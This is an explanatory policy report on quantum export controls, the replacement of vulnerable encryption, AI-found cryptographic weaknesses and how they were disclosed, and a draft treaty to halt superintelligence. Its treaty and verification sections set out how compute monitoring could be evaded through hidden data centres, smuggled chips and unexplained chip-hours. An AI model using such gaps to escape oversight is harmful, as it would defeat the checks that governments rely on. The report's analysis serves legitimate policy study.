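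In 2025 the Japanese company Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN developed a computer with 256 qubits. If an American company built one of the same size but six of its qubits did not work, the remaining 250 would put it in the third row of the table. The company could export it without a licence under this rule if the C-NOT error rate were 0.3%. It would need a licence if engineers reduced the error rate to 0.2%, or if they left it at 0.3% and added 100 working qubits, which would move the computer to the fourth row.

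How officials treat a sale depends on the buyer's location. A British buyer could receive the machine under an exception for countries with equivalent controls. Officials would start from a presumption of refusal for a Chinese buyer. They would normally approve a sale to a buyer in a close partner country that lacks equivalent controls, and would judge most other applications case by case.

### The reasons for the thresholds

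According to Krelina, researchers and companies complained in 2024 that governments had not fully disclosed their reasons for the controls. The nearest thing to an official reply is the explanation in the US rule, where the bureau wrote that the number and quality of qubits together indicate progress better than either does alone. A small machine with excellent qubits might be easier to scale up than a larger one with worse qubits. The bureau expected a "near-term generation" of computers to reach the thresholds and judged that machines this sophisticated warranted national security controls.

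That explains the shape of the scale but not why it starts at 34 qubits. An ordinary computer can exactly simulate 34 perfect qubits by storing 2^34 (about 17 billion) numbers. At 16 bytes each, they take up about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. A machine at the bottom of the scale therefore doesn't threaten encryption. Controlling it makes sense only as an early limit on a technology that may become dangerous later, and researchers could reasonably ask to see the forecast behind that decision.

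The secrecy of the Wassenaar talks may be partly to blame. The national rules are so similar that they are probably based on the blocked proposals, which the members had discussed in confidence.

### Controls in China and Europe

Accounts of China's own controls differ. Krelina writes that rules in force since late 2024 require licences to export quantum computers, communications hardware and cooling equipment, particularly for military or dual-use purposes. RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, a 2025 commentary by Elias Huber, describes narrower controls, mostly on quantum cryptography and cooling components. China's single list of dual-use items took effect on 1 December 2024, but CISTEC's *中国輸出管理法・条例に基づく両用品の統一輸出管理品目リストの公布について* (2025), a Japanese analysis, found that it reorganised existing controls and added essentially nothing new. Any Chinese licence requirement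 for quantum computers is therefore probably older than the list.

China's list uses almost the same numbering system as the EU's, according to CISTEC, so matching the two would be fairly easy technically. Agreement is difficult because the governments want to deny the technology to different countries.

When Krelina's study appeared in July 2025, EU governments were still discussing a list of items that Russia had blocked. On 8 September the European Commission added quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and other such items to the EU's existing control list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Germany, France, Italy and at least four other EU countries had already adopted national lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. A company with offices in several of these countries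 had to check each country's list. Britain's matching entries took effect on 16 December, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

The EU, Britain and the United States now have much of what they wanted from Wassenaar. The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls* reports that the legal scholars Peter Davis, Timo Minssen and Mateo Aboy argue that aligned export controls help keep the technology from adversaries while allies continue to work together. But Russia and China have not committed to controlling their own sales, so either could supply a buyer that the others had refused.

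The United States has continued to tighten its policy. In 2025 it put eight companies with links to China's quantum industry on its Entity List, which prevents them from buying most American goods without a licence. A defence law for 2026 extended the limits on American investment in foreign quantum companies to a group of countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Gorman and Pugh report that, in a June 2026 order on quantum innovation, President Trump expressed interest in aligning investment restrictions with those of allies.

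### Slower access and uncontrolled use

Export controls suit quantum computers much better than AI models, because nobody can download a quantum computer. Many designs work only at temperatures close to absolute zero. The US rule covers the powerful refrigerators these designs need, chips and amplifiers that work in extreme cold, and specially purified silicon and germanium. The four people planning a biological weapon in the earlier example could copy an AI model in an afternoon but could not build a quantum computer in a rented room. Krelina considers the near-term risk from private groups low, though it may rise as hardware becomes cheaper.

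Huber argues that the export controls slow Chinese progress for a time but help China develop its own suppliers. Chinese laboratories used to prefer established foreign equipment. Once they could no longer rely on getting it, they had to buy from local companies and help them improve. Replacing foreign suppliers is easier for quantum equipment than for advanced computer chips, because the quantum supply chain is less deep and specialised. The Chinese company Precilaser has already sold nearly 100 sets of laser equipment to Harvard University.

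A delay could still be valuable, because more countries would finish replacing their encryption before a hostile government could read their messages. But the controls have gaps. More than half of US degrees in quantum science go to temporary residents, and the bureau feared that requiring a licence to share knowledge with each foreign employee would be "devastating" to progress. It therefore gave companies general permission to share controlled quantum software and know-how with staff from countries such as China, as long as they report this every year. The rule also offers little protection against a customer who rents time on a quantum computer over the internet, because it covers exports and the customer never receives any hardware.

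More importantly, the controls do not restrict how owners use their machines. The Trump administration wants to develop a quantum computer for the United States. If an American agency became the first to break common encryption, no export rule would stop it from reading another country's diplomatic messages. Krelina warns that the first states with this ability could secretly read the communications of less advanced ones, many of which also use standard encryption to protect hospitals and energy systems. The controls may affect which state can spy on these countries first, but they do not protect them from that state.

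The controls also serve commercial interests. Gorman and Pugh want the United States, Japan and Europe to coordinate export controls with investment and research, so that designs from their own companies can become the world's standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* notes that some American policymakers have given economic concerns a larger place in national security since the 2010s. The same rule can serve both security and commerce, since keeping a code-breaking machine from a rival protects secrets as well as market share. But the US exception for partners depends on whether they have equivalent export controls. Under a rule designed mainly to prevent catastrophe, it would also depend on how they intended to use the machine.

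### Quantum sensors and nuclear submarines

A different fear is that quantum sensors might help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines so that some weapons would survive a surprise attack. If a government thought its submarines were no longer hidden, it might feel pressure in a crisis to launch their missiles before losing them. A few years ago, some analysts predicted that satellites with quantum sensors would make the oceans almost transparent by detecting the tiny changes a submarine causes in gravity or in the Earth's magnetic field.

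Krelina thinks this fear is overstated because sensors in orbit will not be precise or sensitive enough. In April 2025, China demonstrated a very sensitive quantum magnetometer on a drone, which could help find submarines near a coast. Theoretical models give such instruments a range of only about 10 kilometres even under ideal conditions, compared with a few hundred metres for a conventional magnetometer. Each sensor would therefore cover about 314 square kilometres, so covering the South China Sea would take roughly 11,000 sensors even without any overlap, and covering the world's oceans would take more than a million.

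Submarines can also benefit from quantum technology. They normally have to come up periodically to correct their navigation by satellite, and quantum instruments could let them stay deep for longer. Decoys that imitate a submarine's signature are improving too. Krelina is similarly sceptical of quantum radar, which some expected to reveal stealth aircraft but which remains largely impractical.

The Wassenaar lists already cover some quantum sensors because they describe items by what they can do rather than by the physics behind them. These controls do little to limit China, which is outside the arrangement and makes its own sensors.

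Exaggerated forecasts of what the sensors can do could themselves be dangerous. Krelina calls for more technical research partly to reduce the risk that governments escalate a conflict because they misjudge the technology. India, for example, is investing more in quantum technology than Pakistan and progressing faster. In a crisis, Pakistani commanders might act believing that India can find their forces, whether or not it can.

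## The replacement of the world's encryption

Export controls can delay a hostile government's quantum computer, but new encryption would protect against anyone who builds one. Governments and companies are already switching to it without a treaty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held an open competition for new methods and published the first three standards in August 2024. In December 2026, US officials called for a faster switch because AI models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. The AI companies told the US government about the weaknesses, but no rule required the government to tell other countries, and EU governments complain that they lack the details.

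### How RSA works and how a quantum computer would break it

RSA lets strangers communicate secretly. Anyone can lock a message with the receiver's public key, but only the receiver has the private key that opens it. Both keys come from two secret prime numbers.

Suppose a bank multiplies the primes 3 and 17 to get 51. It publishes 51 and a second number, 5. It then uses the primes to calculate (3 − 1) × (17 − 1), which is 32, and chooses 13 as its private number because 5 × 13 is 65, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 32. A customer who wants to send the number 7 raises it to the power of 5, which gives 16,807, divides by 51 and sends the remainder, 28. The bank raises 28 to the power of 13, divides by 51 and gets a remainder of 7, the customer's original number.

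An eavesdropper who could factor 51 into 3 and 17 could also find the 13. Factoring 51 is easy, but real keys commonly use a product about 617 digits long (2,048 bits). No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor a number that large in a realistic time.

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers efficiently. Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. If you divide successive powers of 2 by 51, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 13, 26 and 1, and then they repeat. Halfway through these eight numbers is 16. The numbers on either side of 16 are 15 and 17, and their product, 255, is a multiple of 51, so each may share a factor with 51. Here 15 shares the factor 3, and 17 is the other prime factor. If the starting number, in this case 2, doesn't yield a factor, the computer tries another.

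The hard part is finding the length of the pattern, which for a real key can be a number with hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for a vast number of powers in one combined state. Measuring that state directly would give only one random remainder, so the algorithm first makes the possibilities interfere. The measurement then gives a strong clue to the length. A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common kind of public-key encryption.

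In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in about eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week, assuming that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Better methods alone had cut the number of qubits needed by a factor of 20 in six years. The number needed is still far greater than the 256 qubits in the computer that Fujitsu and RIKEN developed in 2025.

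### Why data copied today is at risk

A browser and a website use public-key encryption to agree on a shared secret key. A faster cipher, such as AES, then uses that key to encrypt everything else. Quantum computers threaten AES much less than public-key encryption, and longer AES keys can offset the threat. But if a spy records the whole exchange, a quantum computer that can break the public-key step would let the spy recover the shared key and read the rest. Upgrading the website's encryption later won't protect exchanges the spy has already recorded.

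Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of a bank that sends new customers' passport images and facial scans to an outside firm for checking. If the scans are stolen, customers cannot change their faces as they would a password.

Most digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a piece of software, can be replaced a little later than encryption, because a spy cannot use a quantum computer to forge one until a capable machine exists. But the NSA wants operators of US national security systems to prioritize the signatures that protect a device's built-in software, because these may be impossible to change after purchase, MeriTalk reports.

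The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed an inequality for deciding when to start replacing encryption. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number needed to replace the encryption, and z the number until someone has a quantum computer that can break the current encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some data will be exposed while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 5 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is 12 years away. The first two periods total 15 years, which is 3 more than 12, so 3 years of records are exposed. A record sent in the first year is safe because it no longer needs protection when the machine arrives. But a spy who copied records sent between the end of the second year and the end of the fifth could read them while they still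 needed to be secret. To avoid this, the hospital would have to finish the replacement within 2 years.

Nobody knows z. It could also shrink suddenly if someone found a better attack, including one that runs on ordinary computers.

### How NIST chose the new standards

NIST opened its competition in 2016 and accepted 69 candidates from teams around the world. It published the designs so that anyone could try to break them, and many people did. In 2022 researchers broke two schemes that had survived several rounds. One attack took a weekend on a laptop, and the other took about an hour on a single processor core. Researchers found these flaws before banks had installed the schemes.

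The three standards published in 2024 are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a shared key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which create digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions no known method is fast enough to threaten the standards. Both standards use structured lattices, whose regular patterns let a computer store a large grid as a short list of numbers. This makes both standards faster, but an attacker might be able to exploit the patterns. SLH-DSA does not use lattices, and neither does the backup for ML-KEM that NIST chose in 2025.

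Much of the web has already switched to post-quantum encryption. The internet company Cloudflare reported that this encryption protected 73% of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), put the figure for British internet traffic at about 70%. Most people did not have to do anything, because a few companies run the main browsers and cloud services and could update them centrally.

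The rest will be slower, because many devices and programs come with their own encryption, which their owners have to find and replace piece by piece. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* cites an estimate that only 27% of companies will have the necessary protection in time. Cloudflare's figure also reflects little of the encryption in power stations, medical devices or old archives.

### The deadlines

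Press accounts disagree about the deadlines in President Trump's executive order of 22 June 2026. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the order moved the final federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that the order gave agencies until 2035.

The order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires agencies' most valuable and sensitive systems to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by 31 December 2030, and for signatures by 31 December 2031. These deadlines do not cover national security systems, but new purchases for those systems must resist quantum attacks from 1 January 2027. The 2035 date, which does not appear in the order, comes from a memo that the White House budget office issued two days later (Vought (2026), in *Execution of the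 Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). It applies to agencies' remaining systems, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

| | First step | Most important systems | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Plans and inventories in 2026–27 | Keys by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | Binding on agencies |
| Britain | Inventory and plan by 2028 | 2031 | Guidance |
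| EU | Start by the end of 2026 | Critical infrastructure by the end of 2030 | Roadmap agreed by member states |

Britain also aims to finish replacing its encryption by 2035, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* reports that on 25 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Quantum Act, which would let it impose binding deadlines if attacks improved or member states fell behind.

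Under Mosca's inequality, a capable machine that arrived at the end of 2038, 12 years from now, would expose secrets that must last 10 years if they were sent with the old methods after the end of 2028. An American system that met the 2030 deadline for keys would have sent 2 years of exposed secrets, and a lower-priority British system that changed over only at the end of 2035 would have sent 7 years of them.

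Enforcement is national and fairly weak. US agencies must send their plans to the budget office and the National Cyber Director, and the head of the NSA must report to the president every year on national security systems. But the order sets no penalty for agencies that are late, and its requirements depend on Congress providing the money. The order may have more effect through purchasing, because the administration must propose a rule requiring many federal contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030. A company that rebuilds its software to sell to the US government will probably sell the same version elsewhere, much as AI developers may apply EU safety tests to the models they sell worldwide.

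### China's separate standards

The order also directs the secretary of state to encourage "key countries" to adopt NIST's algorithms. China is unlikely to adopt them. It has its own national encryption standards, and in February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited researchers worldwide to propose post-quantum methods for new standards.

Beijing has good reason to be wary. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had put a back door into a random number generator standardised by NIST. NIST withdrew it the next year. Outsiders can inspect the new standards much more thoroughly, and the teams behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA were largely European. But the NSA both spies on foreign governments and protects American secrets, so a rival cannot be sure that the agency would reveal every weakness it knows.

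Separate standards will raise costs for companies that operate in both markets, because they will have to support and test two sets of encryption. But if China's methods were based on different mathematics, one discovery would be less likely to break both sets. That advantage would largely disappear if China also chose structured lattices.

### The published attack on lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results from an unreleased Claude model. The most important describes the attack on structured lattices that CIRG, the panel of cryptographers, judged far from practical. The attack is faster than older ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

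An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an old method takes 2^n steps to break a key of size n, and a new one takes 2^(100√n). For a key of size 40,000, the new method needs far fewer steps, 2^20,000 instead of 2^40,000. But for a key of size 900, it needs 2^3,000 steps instead of 2^900, so an attacker would do better with the old method.

Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of CIRG, said that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far fewer than Anthropic's attack needs against the weakest versions of the two standards. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. A vastly smaller quantum computer could break RSA, so the panel warned against delaying the change. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that another member, Daniele Micciancio, made the same point about companies that might now be tempted to wait.

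Christopher Peikert, also on the panel, thought the papers made lattices without the regular structure look more secure. Anthropic, however, said it had become somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the mathematics behind the two standards. On 3 December NIST said it remained confident in the standards. Both positions are reasonable, because a scheme can be safe today and still not stay safe for as long as its designers hoped.

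The attack does strengthen the case for hybrid schemes, in which two computers use an old encryption method and a new one together, so an attacker has to break both. Many of the experts also urged organisations to build systems whose encryption they can replace quickly. Otherwise, an agency could spend ten years moving to ML-KEM and then have to start again if ML-KEM needed replacing.

This was Anthropic's second such result in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering. HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. It was no longer a candidate 17 hours after the attack became public. According to the newsletter writer qtonicquantum, in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, HAWK's designers had known about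 the attack for weeks because Anthropic had told them in June and coordinated the release with them.

### The discoveries that remain secret

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption "currently in use". These discoveries were separate from those in the lattice papers. The NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up the replacement of their encryption immediately.

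Anthropic and OpenAI explained the difference in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have not named the affected methods and will not publish how they found the flaws or exactly when.

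In its announcement, the NSA wrote of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement with two other US agencies the same day, it said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use. The two statements are compatible, because a spy may already be storing messages that will be readable in a few years. The joint statement would also be accurate if an attack worked now against only a few targets, though there is no published evidence that one does.

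Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggested in its guidance to operators that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, can serve as a stopgap where an upgrade is not yet possible. This offers some reassurance, because the agency would be unlikely to recommend RSA at that size if it knew of a practical attack on it.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, had expected to take several more years to change their systems. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and are paying for the faster change. NIST also plans to retire the old methods sooner than it had intended, but it has given no new dates. Germany's cybersecurity agency said that further advances might force organisations to shorten their schedules considerably. Although Britain knows more than most other countries, it has kept its deadlines.

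### Who was told, and under what rule

The two companies told the US government first, and they say they did so "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA then briefed Britain's NCSC, whose chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Some private companies also heard about the discovery. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" that was "a big deal".

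EU governments worry that Washington is not telling them everything, according to a *Politico* report summarised in Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*. Officials had to assess the risk and calm the public with little reliable information. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expects Europe to get the key facts only after a delay, which he calls very problematic. Even in Washington, two Democratic members of Congress were still asking on 30 November for a classified briefing about AI and encryption.

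No published rule appears to have governed any of this. The June order will require federal contractors to accept reports of encryption flaws in their systems, but it does not require AI companies to report a new mathematical attack to anyone. Companies give the government early access to frontier models voluntarily. A duty to report incidents would not clearly apply either, because a researcher who finds a flaw on a company's own computers has not broken into anything.

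Security researchers usually tell the maker of a faulty product about the flaw, give it time to prepare a repair, often about 90 days, and then publish. That worked for HAWK, which had a small team of designers and no users. It works badly for a flaw in widely used mathematics, because there is no single maker to tell, every country depends on the mathematics, and replacing it takes years. Publishing after 90 days would show attackers how to exploit the flaw long before most hospitals had changed their systems.

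There is a good argument for keeping the details secret, because every additional government that learns how an attack works could use it or have it stolen. But the United States and Britain also collect foreign intelligence, and a flaw that only they understand could help them read other countries' messages. Although there is no public evidence that they are doing so, other governments cannot rule it out, and the longer the secrecy lasts, the more reason they will have to suspect it.

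Secrecy may not last long. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography independently within months, so a third laboratory, perhaps in China, could well do the same. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their research on encryption. The companies appear to be continuing, and their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping people develop attacks on encryption.

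Under a notification rule, governments could agree to tell one another which methods and key sizes to retire first, and by when, without explaining why, so the rule would not have to spread the attack itself. The NSA's public guidance already lists methods to remove, but these were never approved for national security systems, and the guidance does not identify which of them, if any, the new discoveries affect. A ministry in another country with money to replace only half its systems this year cannot tell from the list which half to choose.

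Such a ministry can still protect itself without knowing the secret. NIST's standards are public and free to use, and they protect against criminals and spies who would ignore any treaty. The main obstacles are a lack of money and trained staff, and equipment that cannot run the new methods. Nothing the ministry installs now can protect messages that someone has already copied.

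## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence and how it would be verified

The most detailed proposal for a binding limit on AI is a draft treaty of 15 articles that would halt the development of more capable general-purpose models, perhaps for decades. It would ban large training runs, put most of the world's AI chips under inspection and let members attack data centres in countries that ignored the limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of AI, published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. The methods governments would need to check on one another were also mostly still at the research stage in 2025. Narrower proposals would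 be easier to agree on, but they rely more heavily on safety tests that are not yet dependable.

### What the draft would ban

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft limits the steps that might lead to superintelligence, mainly the compute used for training.

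Developers could use up to 10^22 FLOP to train a model without telling anyone. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Further training of an existing model, which can give it new abilities, would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

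The ban's compute threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They point out that earlier treaties also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

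Governments cannot scrap a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the draft lets people keep using existing models. The four people planning a biological weapon in the earlier example could keep the model they have, but no company could legally train a much better one for them to download. The draft has no separate rules for quantum computers.

The draft controls how developers train models far more tightly than how people use them, because in 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models could do much to bring about superintelligence. That assumption may already be out of date. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control their use, which would be more intrusive. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research, which suggests that a treaty written today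 would need those stricter controls.

### Registering the chips

The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Governments would have to register and monitor any group of connected or neighbouring chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many.

Each member would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find these clusters and move them to declared sites. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, for example to run existing chatbots. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any chips moved. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

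New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Under the draft, members would need approval to sell AI chips to one another, with a presumption that it would be granted.

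An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them running at 40% of full speed would perform 6.4 × 10^15 per second and take about five years to reach the 10^24 limit. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume 50% of full speed and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. On either estimate, breaking the ban with the largest cluster allowed without registration would take impractically long.

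### Why the draft also limits research

That calculation holds only while training methods stay the same. In the past, better methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After two years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^23, and the 16 chips could train it in less than seven months instead of five years. After four years, they would need about three weeks.

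Such a model would still be no more capable than those the draft tolerates. What developers could achieve at the legal limit matters more. After a little over four years, 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today, and 10^26 FLOP is California's threshold for a frontier model.

Regulators could respond by lowering the limit each year. But to enforce the lower limits equally well, they would also have to monitor smaller clusters, of about five chips after one year and two chips after two years. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

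The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that a central technical body classified as prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

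To enforce this, officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and the United States and China would place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to monitor many of them. But people outside those companies could have the same ideas, and tens of thousands more attend the main AI conferences. The draft's closest precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. That law's constitutionality remains unsettled. A similar rule for AI would cover a field in which most of the basic methods are already public.

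### Who would decide and enforce

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. Council decisions would require consensus, and each Council member could veto proposals from the technical body that did the daily work. The Council could also amend the treaty for every member without a vote by countries outside the Council. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who has power over AI and allows the rules to change quickly.

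A member that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory, much as permanent members of the Security Council can under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft compensates by giving both countries permanent access to each other's declared sites and by accepting that both will spy. It also requires members to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

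Countries outside the treaty would find it hard to build a large AI industry. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need permission to sell these countries other fairly advanced chips, including many of those used in phones and cars. This would put strong pressure on a country to join, whether or not it wanted to build dangerous AI.

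If sanctions failed, any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" against it, in a member state or elsewhere. These could include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A strike would have to be proportionate and a last resort. The attacker would have to explain it publicly, stop once the danger had passed and take no territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

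The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which the Charter describes as a response to an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it. A strike on such a country without the Security Council's approval would therefore be very hard to justify in law. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. Against a nuclear-armed country, including either of the treaty's two leaders, the threat would be less believable and carrying it out would be far more dangerous.

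### Checking what the chips are doing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, RAND researchers Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how governments could verify such limits through six largely independent layers of checks on data centres that use thousands of chips for months. If one layer failed, another might still reveal a violation.

| Layer | What it would observe | Main difficulty |
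|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip has run | One side may not trust the chips' maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices on the network | Data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors in the data centre | Power use and other physical signs, for comparison with the declared work | Engineers still have technical problems to solve |
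| Whistleblowers | Violations that employees know about | It depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants' reports and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Governments could start using the three human layers fairly soon. Baker and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that the technical layers would probably not withstand a determined state until engineers had built and tested them properly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly found that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one of them, a secure processor attached to an existing AI chip, in less than two years. Until such devices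 exist, governments could often rely on physical access instead, letting inspectors count chips and install cameras.

The operator would declare what its chips have done, and the sensors would indicate how much work the chips did in total. Inspectors would then repeat a sample of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trust. If the results match and the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing time, the operator cannot have carried out a large secret training run.

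Inspectors would need very accurate records of chip use. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 at 40% of full speed. If inspectors could account for 95% of the chip-hours, the 360,000 left unexplained each month would be too few for such a run, but two months' worth would be enough. Inspectors would have to improve their accuracy or use other evidence to rule out that a single project had used the unexplained hours.

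As a simpler check, inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. Large-scale training requires chips to exchange much more data with chips elsewhere than answering questions does, so the chips could still run existing models but not efficiently train a large new one. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and would not require inspectors to see any code.

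### Finding a hidden data centre

None of these checks works on a site that inspectors do not know about. A very large site is hard to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts even without cooling. That requires power lines that are visible from space, and the site gives off a great deal of heat. Smaller sites are harder to find, as the draft's own estimates show:

| H100s at one site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site |
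|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Probably quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Harder still |

The sites in the middle of the table are the greatest problem, because they might escape notice and could still be used to break the ban within weeks or months. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register the largest clusters on the first day and those of 100 chips by about day 100. They expect the smallest clusters to take until the second year, although the treaty text allows only 120 days.

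Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for buildings. Investigators would compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips each country had declared. If some were missing, they could look for unusual electricity use, study satellite images and interview the technicians who install cooling systems. An inspector would then visit the suspected site. Scher and colleagues suggest checking every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses about as much power as a large data centre.

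The records already have large gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Even 100,000 would be enough for a forbidden run in a few hours if they were all in one place. Each year of delay adds more chips that inspectors would have to trace.

### The cost in secrecy

A French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would have to show its code and data to inspectors, including some from the United States and China, where its strongest competitors are based. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during and after training. It would pass everything it learned to those two governments unfiltered.

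Under the draft's safeguards, inspectors could not remove data from the site, and the system would record who had looked at what. Intelligence agencies and armed forces could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. But the Chatham House paper on AI crises argued that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, and American companies would be unlikely to welcome it either.

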